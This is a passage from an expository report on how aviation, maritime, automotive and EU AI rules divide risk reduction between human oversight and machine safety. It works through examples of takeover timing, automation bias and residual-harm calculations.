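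EASA's approach is simpler, but a single label can make it easy to overlook a fast and dangerous function. The forklift whose operator approves each route might be classified as level 2A, even though the operator cannot supervise its emergency braking. The ordinary safety assessment, which EASA still requires, would have to identify that problem.

The 2024 paper gives guidance for levels 1 and 2 only. EASA (2026) has since released a proposed third issue that extends the guidance to level 3, where the user may be remote or absent. The comment period closed on 12 August 2026.

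EASA is developing formal rules separately. In November 2025 it published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA describes the notice as a response to the high-risk requirements in the EU's AI Act. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal sets requirements that don't depend on a particular technology, instead of amending the existing rules for each sector. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second notice, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to each field of aviation.

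### When a checked tool needs no approval of its own

Manufacturers and maintenance companies also use AI tools on the ground. Aviation authorities may require them to qualify such a tool, which means showing that it is dependable enough for its job. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) said that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. It said an organisation that relies on the output in safety-related work without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

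Suppose a maintenance company uses AI to look for cracks in X-ray images of engine parts. An inspector first reads every image without seeing the AI's answers and rejects any part that looks cracked. The company then re-examines any part that only the AI marked. The tool may need no qualification, because a fault in it might waste some time but can't make the company accept a part that the inspector would have rejected.

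Now suppose the inspector reads only the 50 images that the AI flagged. The other 950 parts go back into service based only on the AI's output, so the tool needs qualification. If the inspector instead looks at all 1,000 images with the AI's marks already on them, the verification is complete but not independent. The inspector may look less carefully at images without marks. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself.

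The principle is sound because it ties the exemption to work that someone actually does. It also limits the savings, because the company that avoids qualification still pays for 1,000 inspections and gains only a second opinion. The exemption can be more worthwhile where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. For example, an AI tool might take hours to produce a maintenance schedule for a large fleet, while a short conventional program could confirm in seconds that no aircraft exceeds its permitted flying hours between inspections.

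EASA applies the principle to tools that approved organisations use, but says only that verified tools "may not require qualification". For AI systems more broadly, it warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

### Shipping: a ready master and a planned fallback

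The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, defined four degrees of autonomy in 2018 for a review of its existing treaties:

- Degree one: the ship has automated processes and decision support, and seafarers on board are ready to take control.
- Degree two: people control the ship from another location, with seafarers on board who can take over.
- Degree three: people control the ship from another location, with no seafarers on board.
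- Degree four: the ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

These degrees combine where people are with who makes the decisions. The same ship could leave port under its crew's control, cross the ocean under software control, and enter harbour under remote control. The degrees also don't show whether anyone supervises a ship that decides for itself.

IMO's code for autonomous ships, the Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) Code, works function by function instead. Its text appears in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). The committee adopted the code in May 2026 and invited governments to apply it to cargo ships from 1 July. The code is voluntary, but IMO plans to bring a mandatory version into force on 1 January 2032, after several years of collecting data from ships in service.

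A ship's certificate comes with a record that divides the voyage into phases. For each phase, the record lists the ship's functions, who or what performs them, who or what supervises them, and where. For example, software might handle collision avoidance in mid-ocean, and a remote operator might take over near the coast.

Under the code, one human master is responsible for the ship at any given time, in every mode of operation, and needs the means to intervene. The master can be at a remote centre, but has to be on board if anyone else is. Crew and remote operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" from autonomous functions. They need "ample time" and enough information to understand the situation first.

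The code does not define ample time, which at sea can be minutes. Suppose two ships, one of them autonomous, approach head-on at 15 knots each, so the gap closes at 30 knots. If a remote operator notices at six nautical miles that the autonomous ship is not giving way, the ships would meet in 12 minutes. At one nautical mile they would meet in two minutes, and a large ship needs much of that time to turn. An operator may therefore have too little time even on a slow vehicle if the error becomes apparent late.

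The master has more time to consider the voyage plan because a ship, like the forklift, can wait for its route. The navigation system may not use or change a plan until the master has checked that it is correct and approved it. For collision avoidance, the code instead requires timely action under the usual rules of the sea.

The override for the navigation system has to be simple to use and work immediately. It also has to be independent of the navigation system, because otherwise the same fault could disable both.

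The code also covers the risk that a remote centre can give its operators too much to supervise. If a government has approved a centre to control one ship, adding a second may mean reviewing the assumptions behind the approval. Watchkeeping duties should be designed to keep operators attentive. The code sets no maximum number of ships per operator, so each government has to judge whether a centre has given its operators too many.

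Every autonomous ship has an operational envelope, the conditions it can handle, including weather, traffic and radio coverage. If the ship leaves the envelope, it should enter a fallback state that its designers have planned and can test, which might mean slowing down, holding position or dropping anchor. The fallback state must not create an intolerable risk. A ship that stops in a busy shipping lane may be worse off than one that keeps moving, so designers may need to provide several independent fallback states. If the ship goes outside those too, its operators turn to contingency plans.

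The code places duties on both people and the machine, but if a ship with no crew loses its communication link, nobody can take over. The ship then has to enter a suitable fallback state by itself and maintain it until someone restores a secure connection.

In at least one place, IMO accepts either a person or a machine as a supervisor. The system that monitors a ship's stability needs continuous supervision by an independent function or by a human operator who can detect its failures. MIL-STD-882E's term "control entity" also does not favor either. Whether a person and a machine are equally good supervisors depends on how well the operator can keep watching a system that rarely fails.

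### Road vehicles: a description and a discount

The best-known levels for cars are in standard J3016 from SAE International, an engineering association. They describe how a person and a driving system share the continuous work of driving.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help, such as emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
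| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises constantly |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions and reaches a safe state by itself | Does not have to take over |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could drive | Does not have to take over |

The levels classify systems but set no safety requirements. They are also a poor guide to where a machine has to be safe without human help. Automatic emergency braking is at level 0 because it acts only for a moment, yet it intervenes when the driver has almost no time left to react. A level 2 system may drive for an hour, but its safety depends on the driver watching all the time.

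Level 3 depends on a takeover, the transfer of control from machine to person while the system is running. United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the car to begin a manoeuvre that brings it to a stop if the driver does not respond to a request to take over. Except in a severe failure, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before beginning this manoeuvre, so it has to keep driving safely until then.

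ISO 26262 turns the driver's abilities into a reduction in required engineering. Engineers rate each hazardous event in three ways:

- Severity runs from S0 for no injuries to S3 for life-threatening or fatal injuries.
- Exposure runs from E0 for situations that are practically impossible to E4 for situations that are common in everyday driving.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and measures how well the people involved can avoid the harm. At C1, at least 99% of drivers or other road users can usually do so. At C2, it is at least 90%, and at C3 it is fewer.

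A table combines the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D, the most demanding. The mildest combinations need only ordinary quality management.

As an illustration, take a cruise control system that fails to brake when the car ahead slows down on a motorway. The crash could kill someone, so severity is S3. Drivers follow other cars much of the time, so exposure is E4. Suppose tests show that 95% of drivers notice and brake in time, which gives C2. The table then gives ASIL C. The driver's contribution is easy to see if severity and exposure stay the same:

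| Controllability | Required integrity |
|---|---|
| C1: at least 99% can avoid the harm | ASIL B |
| C2: at least 90% can | ASIL C |
| C3: fewer than 90% can | ASIL D |

Under ASIL D, the target is fewer than one random hardware failure that could cause the hazard per 100 million operating hours. Under ASIL B or C, it is fewer than one per 10 million. The recommended methods for developing and testing software are also stricter under ASIL D.

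Unlike the control categories in MIL-STD-882E, controllability has percentages that engineers can test, at least in principle, but strong evidence requires many drivers. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of drivers can cope, a manufacturer needs 29 drivers in a row to succeed, because 0.9 to the power of 29 is just under 0.05. Showing 99% takes 299. The test drivers also have to be as distracted and as trusting as real customers, which is hard to arrange in an experiment.

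Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, has objected to giving this credit to self-driving cars. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016), Koopman and Michael Wagner argued that a fully autonomous car has no driver who can be counted on to handle a failure. Controllability should therefore be rated C3. The cruise control fault in the example would rise from ASIL C to ASIL D, although the crash and the traffic are the same. A fault previously rated C1 would rise by two levels.

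A manufacturer could reply that controllability covers everyone involved, not just the driver, because a pedestrian may step out of the way of a slow car or another motorist may swerve. That is fair for some low-speed hazards, but relying on it at motorway speed would be reckless. The objection to relying on people's reactions is strong, and it also applies to a level 3 car whose driver is reading when a fault needs an immediate response.

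Bringing a large trained driving system up to ASIL D may be impractical, for the same reasons that Nagy and colleagues gave for the strictest military software tasks. Koopman and Wagner suggested letting complex software drive the car while a simpler monitor, built to the higher integrity level, checks that the software's commands are safe and shuts the software down if they aren't. The car also needs a way to reach a safe state afterwards, because shutting down the driving software on a motorway is dangerous.

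Even a perfect ASIL D process would not cover every hazard, because ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a software bug. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed, such as a camera system mistaking a white lorry for the sky. An attentive driver can sometimes compensate for either kind of hazard, so removing the driver makes both harder to deal with.

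### European Union law: oversight as a legal duty

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight for all AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for listed uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure, and safety components of certain regulated products. Under Article 14, providers (those who develop a system or put their name on it) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively during use.

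Article 14 of the Act says that oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", though the Act has no scale of autonomy. The provider builds some measures into the system before sale, where technically feasible, and identifies others for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to put in place. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

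The provider of a system that ranks job applicants might build a screen that shows the reasons for each score and a control that lets a recruiter reverse it. The provider might also specify that recruiters need training and enough time to read the original applications. The employer then has to supply both. The built-in controls are of little use if the employer expects each recruiter to review 500 rankings an hour.

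The Act requires, "as appropriate and proportionate", that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and stay aware of automation bias. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must generally also confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some law enforcement, migration and border uses.

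Most of Article 14 therefore concerns what people can do, and the provider has to do much of the work to make that possible. Article 14 suits a hiring system better than a forklift's emergency braking. A person could watch how the forklift performs over a shift and withdraw it after a near miss, but the braking itself has to meet Article 15, which requires accuracy and robustness and mentions backup and fail-safe plans. Article 14 also directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the Act's other requirements are met, which resembles the safety engineer's usual order of preference.

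Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft, cars or marine equipment. Instead, the Act requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes rules under the existing laws for those sectors. NPA 2025-07 is part of that process for aviation.

The start date has been in dispute. Under the original timetable, according to the European Commission, most duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, would apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these duties until supporting standards were ready, but no later than 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The law firm Osborne Clarke has marked up the proposed amendments in *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission*. To tell whether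 Article 14 already binds a particular system, providers and deployers therefore need the consolidated law, with any amendments that have taken effect, rather than the 2024 text alone.

### How the schemes compare

ISO 26262 and EASA's principle for tools come closest to letting reliable human checking directly reduce the work required on the machine. The other rules and standards more often give people and machines separate duties.

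| Scheme | Basis for grading | If a person can catch the error in time | If nobody can | Where the burden falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear regulators' chart | Autonomy and significance of failure | Verify the output robustly before use | Make the AI work properly or contain its failure | On verification in region three, on the machine in region four |
| EASA's AI levels | The user's authority, with criticality assessed separately | The user oversees and can override, but limits on critical uses remain | Level 3 guidance is still a proposal | On both at level 2, increasingly on the machine at level 3 |
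| EASA's principle for tools | Reliance on unchecked output | Full, independent verification may remove the need for qualification | Qualify the tool to match the risk | On whoever verifies, otherwise on the tool |
| MASS Code | Each function and mode of operation | Provide time, information and an independent override | Enter a planned fallback state | On both |
| SAE levels | Division of the driving task | The driver supervises or takes over on request | The system reaches a safe state itself | The levels describe roles but set no safety requirements |
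| ISO 26262 | Severity, exposure and controllability | Lower the integrity level | Rate controllability C3, which raises the integrity level | Moves to the machine as controllability falls |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Risk, autonomy and context | Give competent people the means to oversee and stop the system | Oversight still applies, alongside robustness under Article 15 | On people, with tools from the provider |

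## Dividing risk reduction between people and machines: arguments and calculations

ISO 26262, the MASS Code and the AI Act all rely on people to catch some of a machine's errors. An engineer with a fixed budget still has to decide whether to spend it on training and staffing or on a better machine. Researchers have argued about this choice since the early 1980s, partly because changing the machine also changes how well people can supervise it. Some of the disagreement is about what "human control" means, and some is about arithmetic.

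### The work that automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described industrial plants where engineers automate normal operation but keep an operator for emergencies. Engineers may automate because they consider operators unreliable, but they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. The operator gets the rest, usually watching for faults and taking over when one occurs.

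Taking over from an automatic controller requires skills that fade without practice. Experienced operators can change a plant's output smoothly with few adjustments. Inexperienced operators overshoot and correct, so the output swings around the target. After months of watching the controller, a skilled operator may perform like a beginner. When a takeover is necessary, something is probably wrong with the plant, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

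The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly has had no such preparation and must act on very little information.

Watching for faults is also hard. Bainbridge cited laboratory research on vigilance to argue that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can detect faults, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Hiring unskilled monitors wouldn't help either. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) notes that they would not know what to look for and would be useless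 if they had to take over.

A good controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a tank has a slow leak, and the controller keeps the level steady by opening the inlet valve a little further each hour. The operator sees a normal level until the valve is fully open. The level then drops quickly, leaving little time to intervene, even though the leak began hours earlier. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to detect unusual movements in their own controls and to fail obviously.

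The other remedies include hands-on control for a short period in each shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators rarely deal with real problems. The paper gives good reasons to expect people to become worse at intervening, but no failure rates, so a designer cannot use it to estimate how much worse.

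### High automation with high human control

Shneiderman agrees that excessive automation is dangerous, but rejects the assumption that more automation has to mean less human control. He blames the ten-level scale for presenting designers with a false choice, and puts automation and human control on separate axes instead. One of his examples is a pump that gives pain relief to hospital patients:

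| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, and a simple lock prevents doses that are too frequent or too large in total | The patient squeezes a trigger, software adjusts the dose to the patient and prevents an overdose, and hospital staff monitor the pumps |
| Low human control | A bag drips a fixed dose | The machine chooses each dose from sensor data, without knowing how much pain the patient feels |

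Shneiderman prefers the design with high human control and high automation. It works because the patient and the machine control different things. The patient decides when to ask for pain relief, which no sensor can judge as well. The machine enforces the limits, typically a wait of 6 to 10 minutes between doses and a maximum total dose over one to four hours. The patient does not have to supervise the software, and the limits still hold if a confused patient keeps squeezing the trigger. Similarly, lift passengers choose the floor while automatic systems stop the car from falling.

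Bainbridge's operators had to catch the machine's own mistakes, a problem these examples don't address. The staff who monitor the pumps would have the same job. Shneiderman imagines one centre monitoring hundreds of pumps, and a nurse there could easily miss the one giving the wrong dose. He acknowledges that loss of skill and vigilance remain difficult problems. He also calls for objective measures of both axes, because without them two engineers could place the same pump in different quadrants.

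Critics of human supervision argue that many machines act too quickly for people to supervise. Marea de Koning, who studies the safety of off-road machinery, takes this view in Tampere University's *Advancing the safety of AI-driven machinery requires closer collaboration with humans* (2024). De Koning considers human intervention an impractical safeguard for autonomous machinery and wants the machine to manage its own behaviour safely. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* also warns that the speed and scale of many systems leave people no time to challenge them.

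Liu and Xu (2025) write in *Human-controllable AI* that autonomous systems outpace human reactions and make direct supervision impossible, but they also want people to make the final decision in high-risk work, such as robotic surgery. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, also insists that people keep ultimate authority.

The two demands are compatible if people exercise their authority in advance. A surgeon could mark the tissue that a robot must not touch, and the robot could then stop itself at the boundary faster than the surgeon could react. The demands conflict if the surgeon has to approve every small movement. Shneiderman acknowledges the same point about speed by making an exception for airbags and pacemakers. The hard cases are functions that give a person some time to intervene, but perhaps not enough.

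### Whether levels predict how people perform

A level of autonomy would be more useful in these cases if it predicted how well people intervene. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) reviews a debate on this question, which Kaber had opened with an article in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. Kaber wanted to keep the levels but add detailed descriptions of how people respond at each one, both in normal operation and when something goes wrong. In an example from EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Kaber's version of level 3 would give the driver more to do than the SAE's, particularly in navigating and in monitoring the road and the system.

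In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning replied that researchers should consider dropping levels. They examined a 2014 review of 18 experiments that supporters used as evidence that levels predict performance. Only four of the experiments included participants who were not students. They compared these four with their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear operators worked in a full-scale simulator.

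Routine performance on the main task improved with more automation in one of the five experiments, worsened in another and showed no significant relationship in the other three. Only one of the five, with air traffic controllers, had a result for performance after people went back to manual control, and that showed no significant relationship either.

A small experiment can miss a real effect, so these results don't prove that the level is irrelevant. But they give only weak support to a safety case that assumes people will perform well because a system has a particular level. How people perform when they have to take over matters most for such a case, and it is the result with the least data.

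Jamieson and Skraaning also reported that several airlines had defined rigid levels for their pilots and later abandoned them. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in many combinations, and these don't fit on a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, nobody said yes when a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful.

Others wanted to revise the levels or give them a smaller role. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that a revised model could address some of Kaber's concerns. In Kaber's summary of the debate, Mica Endsley saw the level of automation as one factor among several, including display design, while Missy Cummings thought levels were useful only for classifying systems. Sheridan, who had helped invent the levels, doubted that dividing work between people and machines could become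 a science. He expected it to remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error" (quoted in EE World).

Kaber later suggested that designers use the levels only to sketch a system, and then use other methods to study its tasks and test prototypes. That is a sensible use of a rough classification, but a safety case needs an estimate of how often a person will correct a particular error in the time available.

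### A formula for the remaining harm

A simple model can show how that figure affects safety. It has four quantities:

- N is the number of encounters a year in which a machine error could hurt someone.
- p is the probability that the machine makes a harmful error in an encounter.
- r is the probability that a person corrects such an error in time.
- q is the probability that a person wrongly intervenes when the machine is working properly, and causes harm by doing so.

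In each encounter, the machine either makes an error, with probability p, or works properly, with probability 1 − p. An error causes harm if nobody corrects it, which has probability p(1 − r). When the machine works properly, a person can still cause harm, which has probability (1 − p)q. The expected number of harmful events a year is therefore:

N[p(1 − r) + (1 − p)q]

Without anyone to intervene, there would be Np harmful events a year. Subtracting the number with intervention shows that the person prevents N[pr − (1 − p)q] of them a year on balance. Intervention therefore helps only if pr is greater than (1 − p)q, meaning that people prevent more harm by correcting errors than they cause by interfering.

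Suppose a warehouse's forklifts encounter pedestrians 100,000 times a year, and the machine makes a harmful error in one of every 10,000 encounters. That gives ten errors a year. If a supervisor corrects 90% of them, one goes uncorrected. These figures are invented, and q is zero for now because stopping a slow truck is usually safe.

The warehouse then considers better machines, whose errors the supervisor may be less likely to catch:

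| Machine | Errors a year | Share corrected | Uncorrected errors a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 90% | 1 |
| Five times better | 2 | 90% | 0.2 |
| Five times better | 2 | 50% | 1 |
| Ten times better | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| Twenty times better | 0.5 | 0% | 0.5 |

A supervisor who corrects 90% of a machine's errors reduces harm by a factor of ten. If the machine improves to make a fifth as many errors but the supervisor's correction rate falls to 50%, harm stays the same. If the supervisor stops catching errors altogether, the machine has to make a tenth as many errors to keep harm at the same level, and a twentieth as many to halve it. In general, if the supervisor originally corrects a fraction r of errors, the machine has to improve by a factor of 1/(1 − r) to make up for losing the supervisor completely. For a supervisor who corrects 99% of errors, that factor is 100.

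Both sides of the debate can therefore be right about different machines. Bainbridge's warning is most serious when the machine improves only modestly and the operator was very effective before the change. An engineer has a good case for removing the operator if the machine improves enough to make up for losing the operator, and the formula gives how much improvement is required.

There are good reasons to expect r to fall as machines improve. Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, describes an "automation conundrum": the more reliable the automation, the less likely its operators are to notice critical information and take over successfully. Kaber describes a similar problem in cars. Drivers let the car handle small corrections but remain responsible for rarer, more difficult hazards. If their skill at handling moderately difficult hazards fades before engineers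 can automate that task too, the roads may become more dangerous for a time.

The formula can also be used to estimate the value of training. With the original forklift, training that raises r from 50% to 90% prevents four harmful events a year. With the machine that is twenty times better, the same improvement prevents 0.2 a year, or one every five years. Bainbridge was right that operators of reliable machines may need more training to stay competent, but each hour of that training prevents less harm. The training may still be worth paying for when the harm is a death. The warehouse should first compare it with how much harm a second sensor would prevent for the same money.

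Wrong interventions also matter more as the machine improves. A supervisor who corrects 90% of the original machine's errors does more good than harm if they interfere harmfully in fewer than about one in 11,000 encounters. With the twenty-times-better machine, the limit is about one in 222,000. Suppose a supervisor of that machine corrects half its errors but causes an accident in one of every 200,000 encounters, perhaps because a sudden stop throws a load off the forks. The warehouse would have 0.75 harmful events a year with the supervisor and 0.5 without.

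The model treats all harmful events as equally bad, which is reasonable for collisions with pedestrians. If a dropped load usually damages only goods, a designer should give it less weight than a collision.

### How the time available changes the result

The probability that a person intervenes successfully depends on how long they have to respond. A few people usually take much longer than most. Engineers can represent response times with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the response time follows a bell curve.

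In an invented group, the median response time is 4 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the natural-logarithm scale. The share who respond within t seconds is Φ(ln(t/4)/0.5), where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below x. For 7 seconds, ln(7/4)/0.5 is about 1.12, so about 87% of the group respond within that time.

| Intervention time | Share who respond in time |
|---|---|
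| 1 second | 0.3% |
| 3 seconds | 28% |
| 7 seconds | 87% |
| 14 seconds | 99% |

Losing 4 of the 7 seconds cuts the success rate by more than two-thirds. The curve also applies only if everyone is watching when the first sign appears. If a supervisor of ten trucks is looking elsewhere half the time and no alarm sounds, the 99% success rate for a 14-second error could fall to about 50%.

A supervisor's overall success rate can fall even if their alertness and skill don't change. Suppose nine of the original forklift's ten errors a year are wrong turns, which allow 14 seconds to intervene, and one is a failure to brake for a pedestrian, which allows one second. By the same curve, the supervisor corrects almost all the wrong turns and almost never prevents the braking failure. The overall success rate is therefore about 90%, which leaves about one error a year uncorrected.

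The manufacturer then improves the navigation software and eliminates eight of the nine wrong turns, which cuts the truck's errors from ten a year to two. The supervisor would have caught those eight anyway, so one error a year still goes uncorrected. Because the supervisor can correct only one of the two remaining errors, r drops to about 50%.

An average intervention time would hide this problem. The two remaining errors allow an average of 7.5 seconds, and the curve gives a success rate of about 90% for that time. The true rate is about 50%, because the extra time available to correct a wrong turn doesn't help avoid a pedestrian in front of the truck. A safety case should therefore estimate r separately for each kind of error, or at least for fast and slow ones.

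The calculation also indicates where to spend money. An automatic brake that stops for pedestrians would remove most of the remaining harm, while better navigation or a more attentive supervisor would remove almost none. Bainbridge proposed a similar rule for industrial plants. If a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the cost. If nobody can provide one and failure would have unacceptable consequences, the plant should not be built.

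For slower failures, Bainbridge suggested that operators could gain time with a few responses they had practised until they were automatic. If the emergency requires more actions than one person can complete, the machine should do some and a highly practised operator the rest. When a plant can shut down simply and cheaply, it should do so by itself. An aircraft in flight can't shut down, so a person or a machine has to stabilise it first.

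### When the same cause defeats both

Multiplying p by 1 − r is correct only if r is the person's success rate at catching the errors that the machine actually makes. Engineers may instead measure how often people notice hazards in general. This underestimates the risk if the conditions that cause the machine's errors also make hazards harder for people to notice.

Suppose 10% of the forklift's 100,000 encounters take place in dusty air. The supervisor can prevent 95% of developing collisions in clear air but only 45% in dust. If the warehouse tests the supervisor with staged hazards in a representative mix of conditions, the average success rate is 90%. If the machine makes ten errors a year, multiplying by the 10% failure rate gives a prediction of one uncorrected error a year.

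But dust also affects the truck's sensors, so suppose eight of the ten errors occur in dusty air. The supervisor misses 5% of the two errors in clear air and 55% of the eight in dust, for a total of 4.5 a year. This is 4.5 times the estimate, although the machine's error rate and the supervisor's average score were both accurate. The warehouse could avoid the mistake by testing the supervisor on recorded cases in which the truck failed.

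The machine can also mislead the person directly, as when an operator sees only the truck's own map. The University of York recommends sources of knowledge separate from the system and, where none exist, more assurance of the system itself. In the dusty warehouse, a camera mounted on the truck would not be separate enough, because the dust would affect it as well as the truck's sensors.

Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, shows how much the choice of method can matter in a calculation for an industrial plant. The example is a vessel that separates gas from liquid and could explode if its pressure rises too far. Four layers of protection stand between a disturbance and an accident:

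| Layer | Who or what acts | Assumed probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pressure control | Machine | 1 in 100 |
| Response to an alarm | Operator | 1 in 10 |
| Automatic safety system | Machine | 1 in 100 |
| Manual shutdown | Operator | 1 in 100 |

Wen assumed that some disturbance is always present and multiplied the four probabilities, which gives an accident probability of one in 10 million. This method, called layer of protection analysis, is common in the chemical industry. It is valid only if the layers fail independently.

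The weakest assumption is that the operator would fail to shut the plant down manually only one time in 100. Wen lists that figure for a trained person who is not under stress. By the time a manual shutdown is necessary, the pressure control, the alarm response and the automatic safety system have all failed, so the operator is likely to be under considerable stress. The same operator may also have just missed the alarm. If someone who missed the alarm had a 50% chance of failing to shut the plant down, the accident probability would be one in 200,000, fifty times as high.

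Wen then built a Bayesian network, a diagram that links causes to effects and gives the probability of each effect for every combination of its causes. The network includes ten kinds of machine failure, such as faulty sensors and lost power, and fifteen influences on people. Mental fatigue, for example, has an error probability of 20% to 30%. The accident probability was 7.6 in a million with the most favourable inputs and 110 in a million with the least favourable, about 76 and 1,100 times the result from simple multiplication.

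The two calculations also use different failure rates, so shared causes don't explain all of that difference. In the network, a sensor alone has a 10.5% to 21.5% chance of failing, whereas the simpler method gives the whole pressure-control layer a 1% chance. Wen acknowledges that some probabilities came from expert judgment and that the ranges are suitable only for comparisons. The model covers conventional controls and alarms, which Wen counts as AI, but not controllers that use machine learning.

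When Wen changes from the favourable inputs to the unfavourable ones, the network's estimate of the chance that the plant needs a manual shutdown falls from about 0.29% to 0.13%. It should rise, because every component is at least as likely to fail as before. The table or the network probably contains an error, so the exact accident figures deserve little confidence.

Wen concludes that companies should give more attention to human reliability because it has more room for improvement than machine reliability. The multiplication doesn't support this conclusion, since halving the failure rate of any layer halves the accident probability. The best choice depends on which improvement costs least and whether it will still work when the other layers have failed. A pressure relief valve that opens mechanically might be better than another training course by both criteria, since neither a stressed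 operator nor a faulty sensor can stop it from opening.

### How a reactor takeover can fail

A single value for r also conceals the steps that a person and a machine have to complete together. Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, examined these steps for compact nuclear reactors whose controls might include AI. They work at the engineering firm Mott MacDonald, and they define five levels of automation:

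| Level | Division of control |
|---|---|
| 1. Manual | A person monitors, decides and acts |
| 2. Basic | A person decides with help from alarms and displays |
| 3. Intermediate | A person and the machine share control, and the person can override it or step in when set triggers occur |
| 4. High | The machine is in control under constant supervision, and the person steps in during an emergency or at the machine's request |
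| 5. Full | The machine makes all control decisions, and people handle matters such as maintenance |

Takeovers between person and machine happen only at levels 3 and 4. At level 3, the triggers include a fault in the automation and a reading outside its safety margin. A reactor that moves from level 2 to level 3 therefore gains the hazard of takeovers, even if the machine performs its tasks better than people did. Level 5 would remove that hazard, but Mascherona and colleagues do not consider full autonomy practical for nuclear plants.

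The danger does not depend on AI. In a 2010 incident cited by the paper, at the US power station Arkansas Nuclear One, an incomplete switch from automatic to manual operation of a control rod led to excessive power within about 40 seconds. On the invented response curve, almost everyone would react within that time, but a prompt reaction is not enough if the person doesn't complete the switch.

Mascherona and colleagues used Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis to find other ways for a takeover to fail. In this method, engineers list the actions that control a process and ask when each would be dangerous, for example if someone omits it, does it at the wrong time or stops too soon. The table gives some of the results.

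| Step | Unsafe action by the person | Unsafe action by the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Watching for triggers | Doesn't watch, or keeps watching after a trigger has appeared | Misses or misreads a trigger, or stops checking before the takeover is complete |
| Requesting a takeover | Asks for control too late, or asks during a phase that the machine should control | Doesn't ask the person to take over, or asks too late |
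| Taking control | Doesn't take over, doesn't finish, or takes over without understanding the situation | Doesn't take over from an incapacitated person, or does so too late |

A person can also hand control back to the machine while a trigger still shows that the machine is faulty. Several of these actions could cause harm when the machine is working properly, so they belong under q in the formula, and a designer who looks only at r would overlook them.

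The causes on the human side include too much or too little trust, poor training and distraction. Those on the machine side include faulty sensor data, power loss, radiation damage, wrong assumptions in the software's requirements and gaps in its training data. An operator may also miss information because a display is badly designed, obstructed or switched off. Some of these causes can affect both sides. For example, a faulty temperature sensor could prevent the machine from detecting a trigger and show the operator a normal reading.

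The analysis has no probabilities, but it explains why r can be lower than a designer expects. Suppose a takeover has four steps: the machine detects a trigger, it alerts the operator, the operator understands the situation, and the operator takes control. If each step succeeds 95% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, the takeover succeeds only 81% of the time. A test that begins when the alert sounds would miss failures in the first two steps.

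Mascherona and colleagues recommend structured handover procedures with backups, better operator training and displays, and measures to prevent excessive trust in the AI. UK law requires nuclear operators to keep reducing risk until further measures would be grossly disproportionate to their benefits. Mascherona and colleagues would meet that standard by addressing every known cause, following established good practice and adding safety margins for unidentified causes. They have not yet applied the method to a particular plant but suggest automated reactor start-up as a first case.

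They conclude that automation should support human judgment instead of replacing it. Some of the hazards they identify are evidence against this, because they involve a person taking back control during a phase that only the machine can manage safely. For such a phase, the designer may need to block manual takeover while keeping a separate way to shut the reactor down. If the phase is also too fast for an operator to request a shutdown, the shutdown has to be automatic and independent of the AI.

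## Experiments on people supervising and taking over from automation

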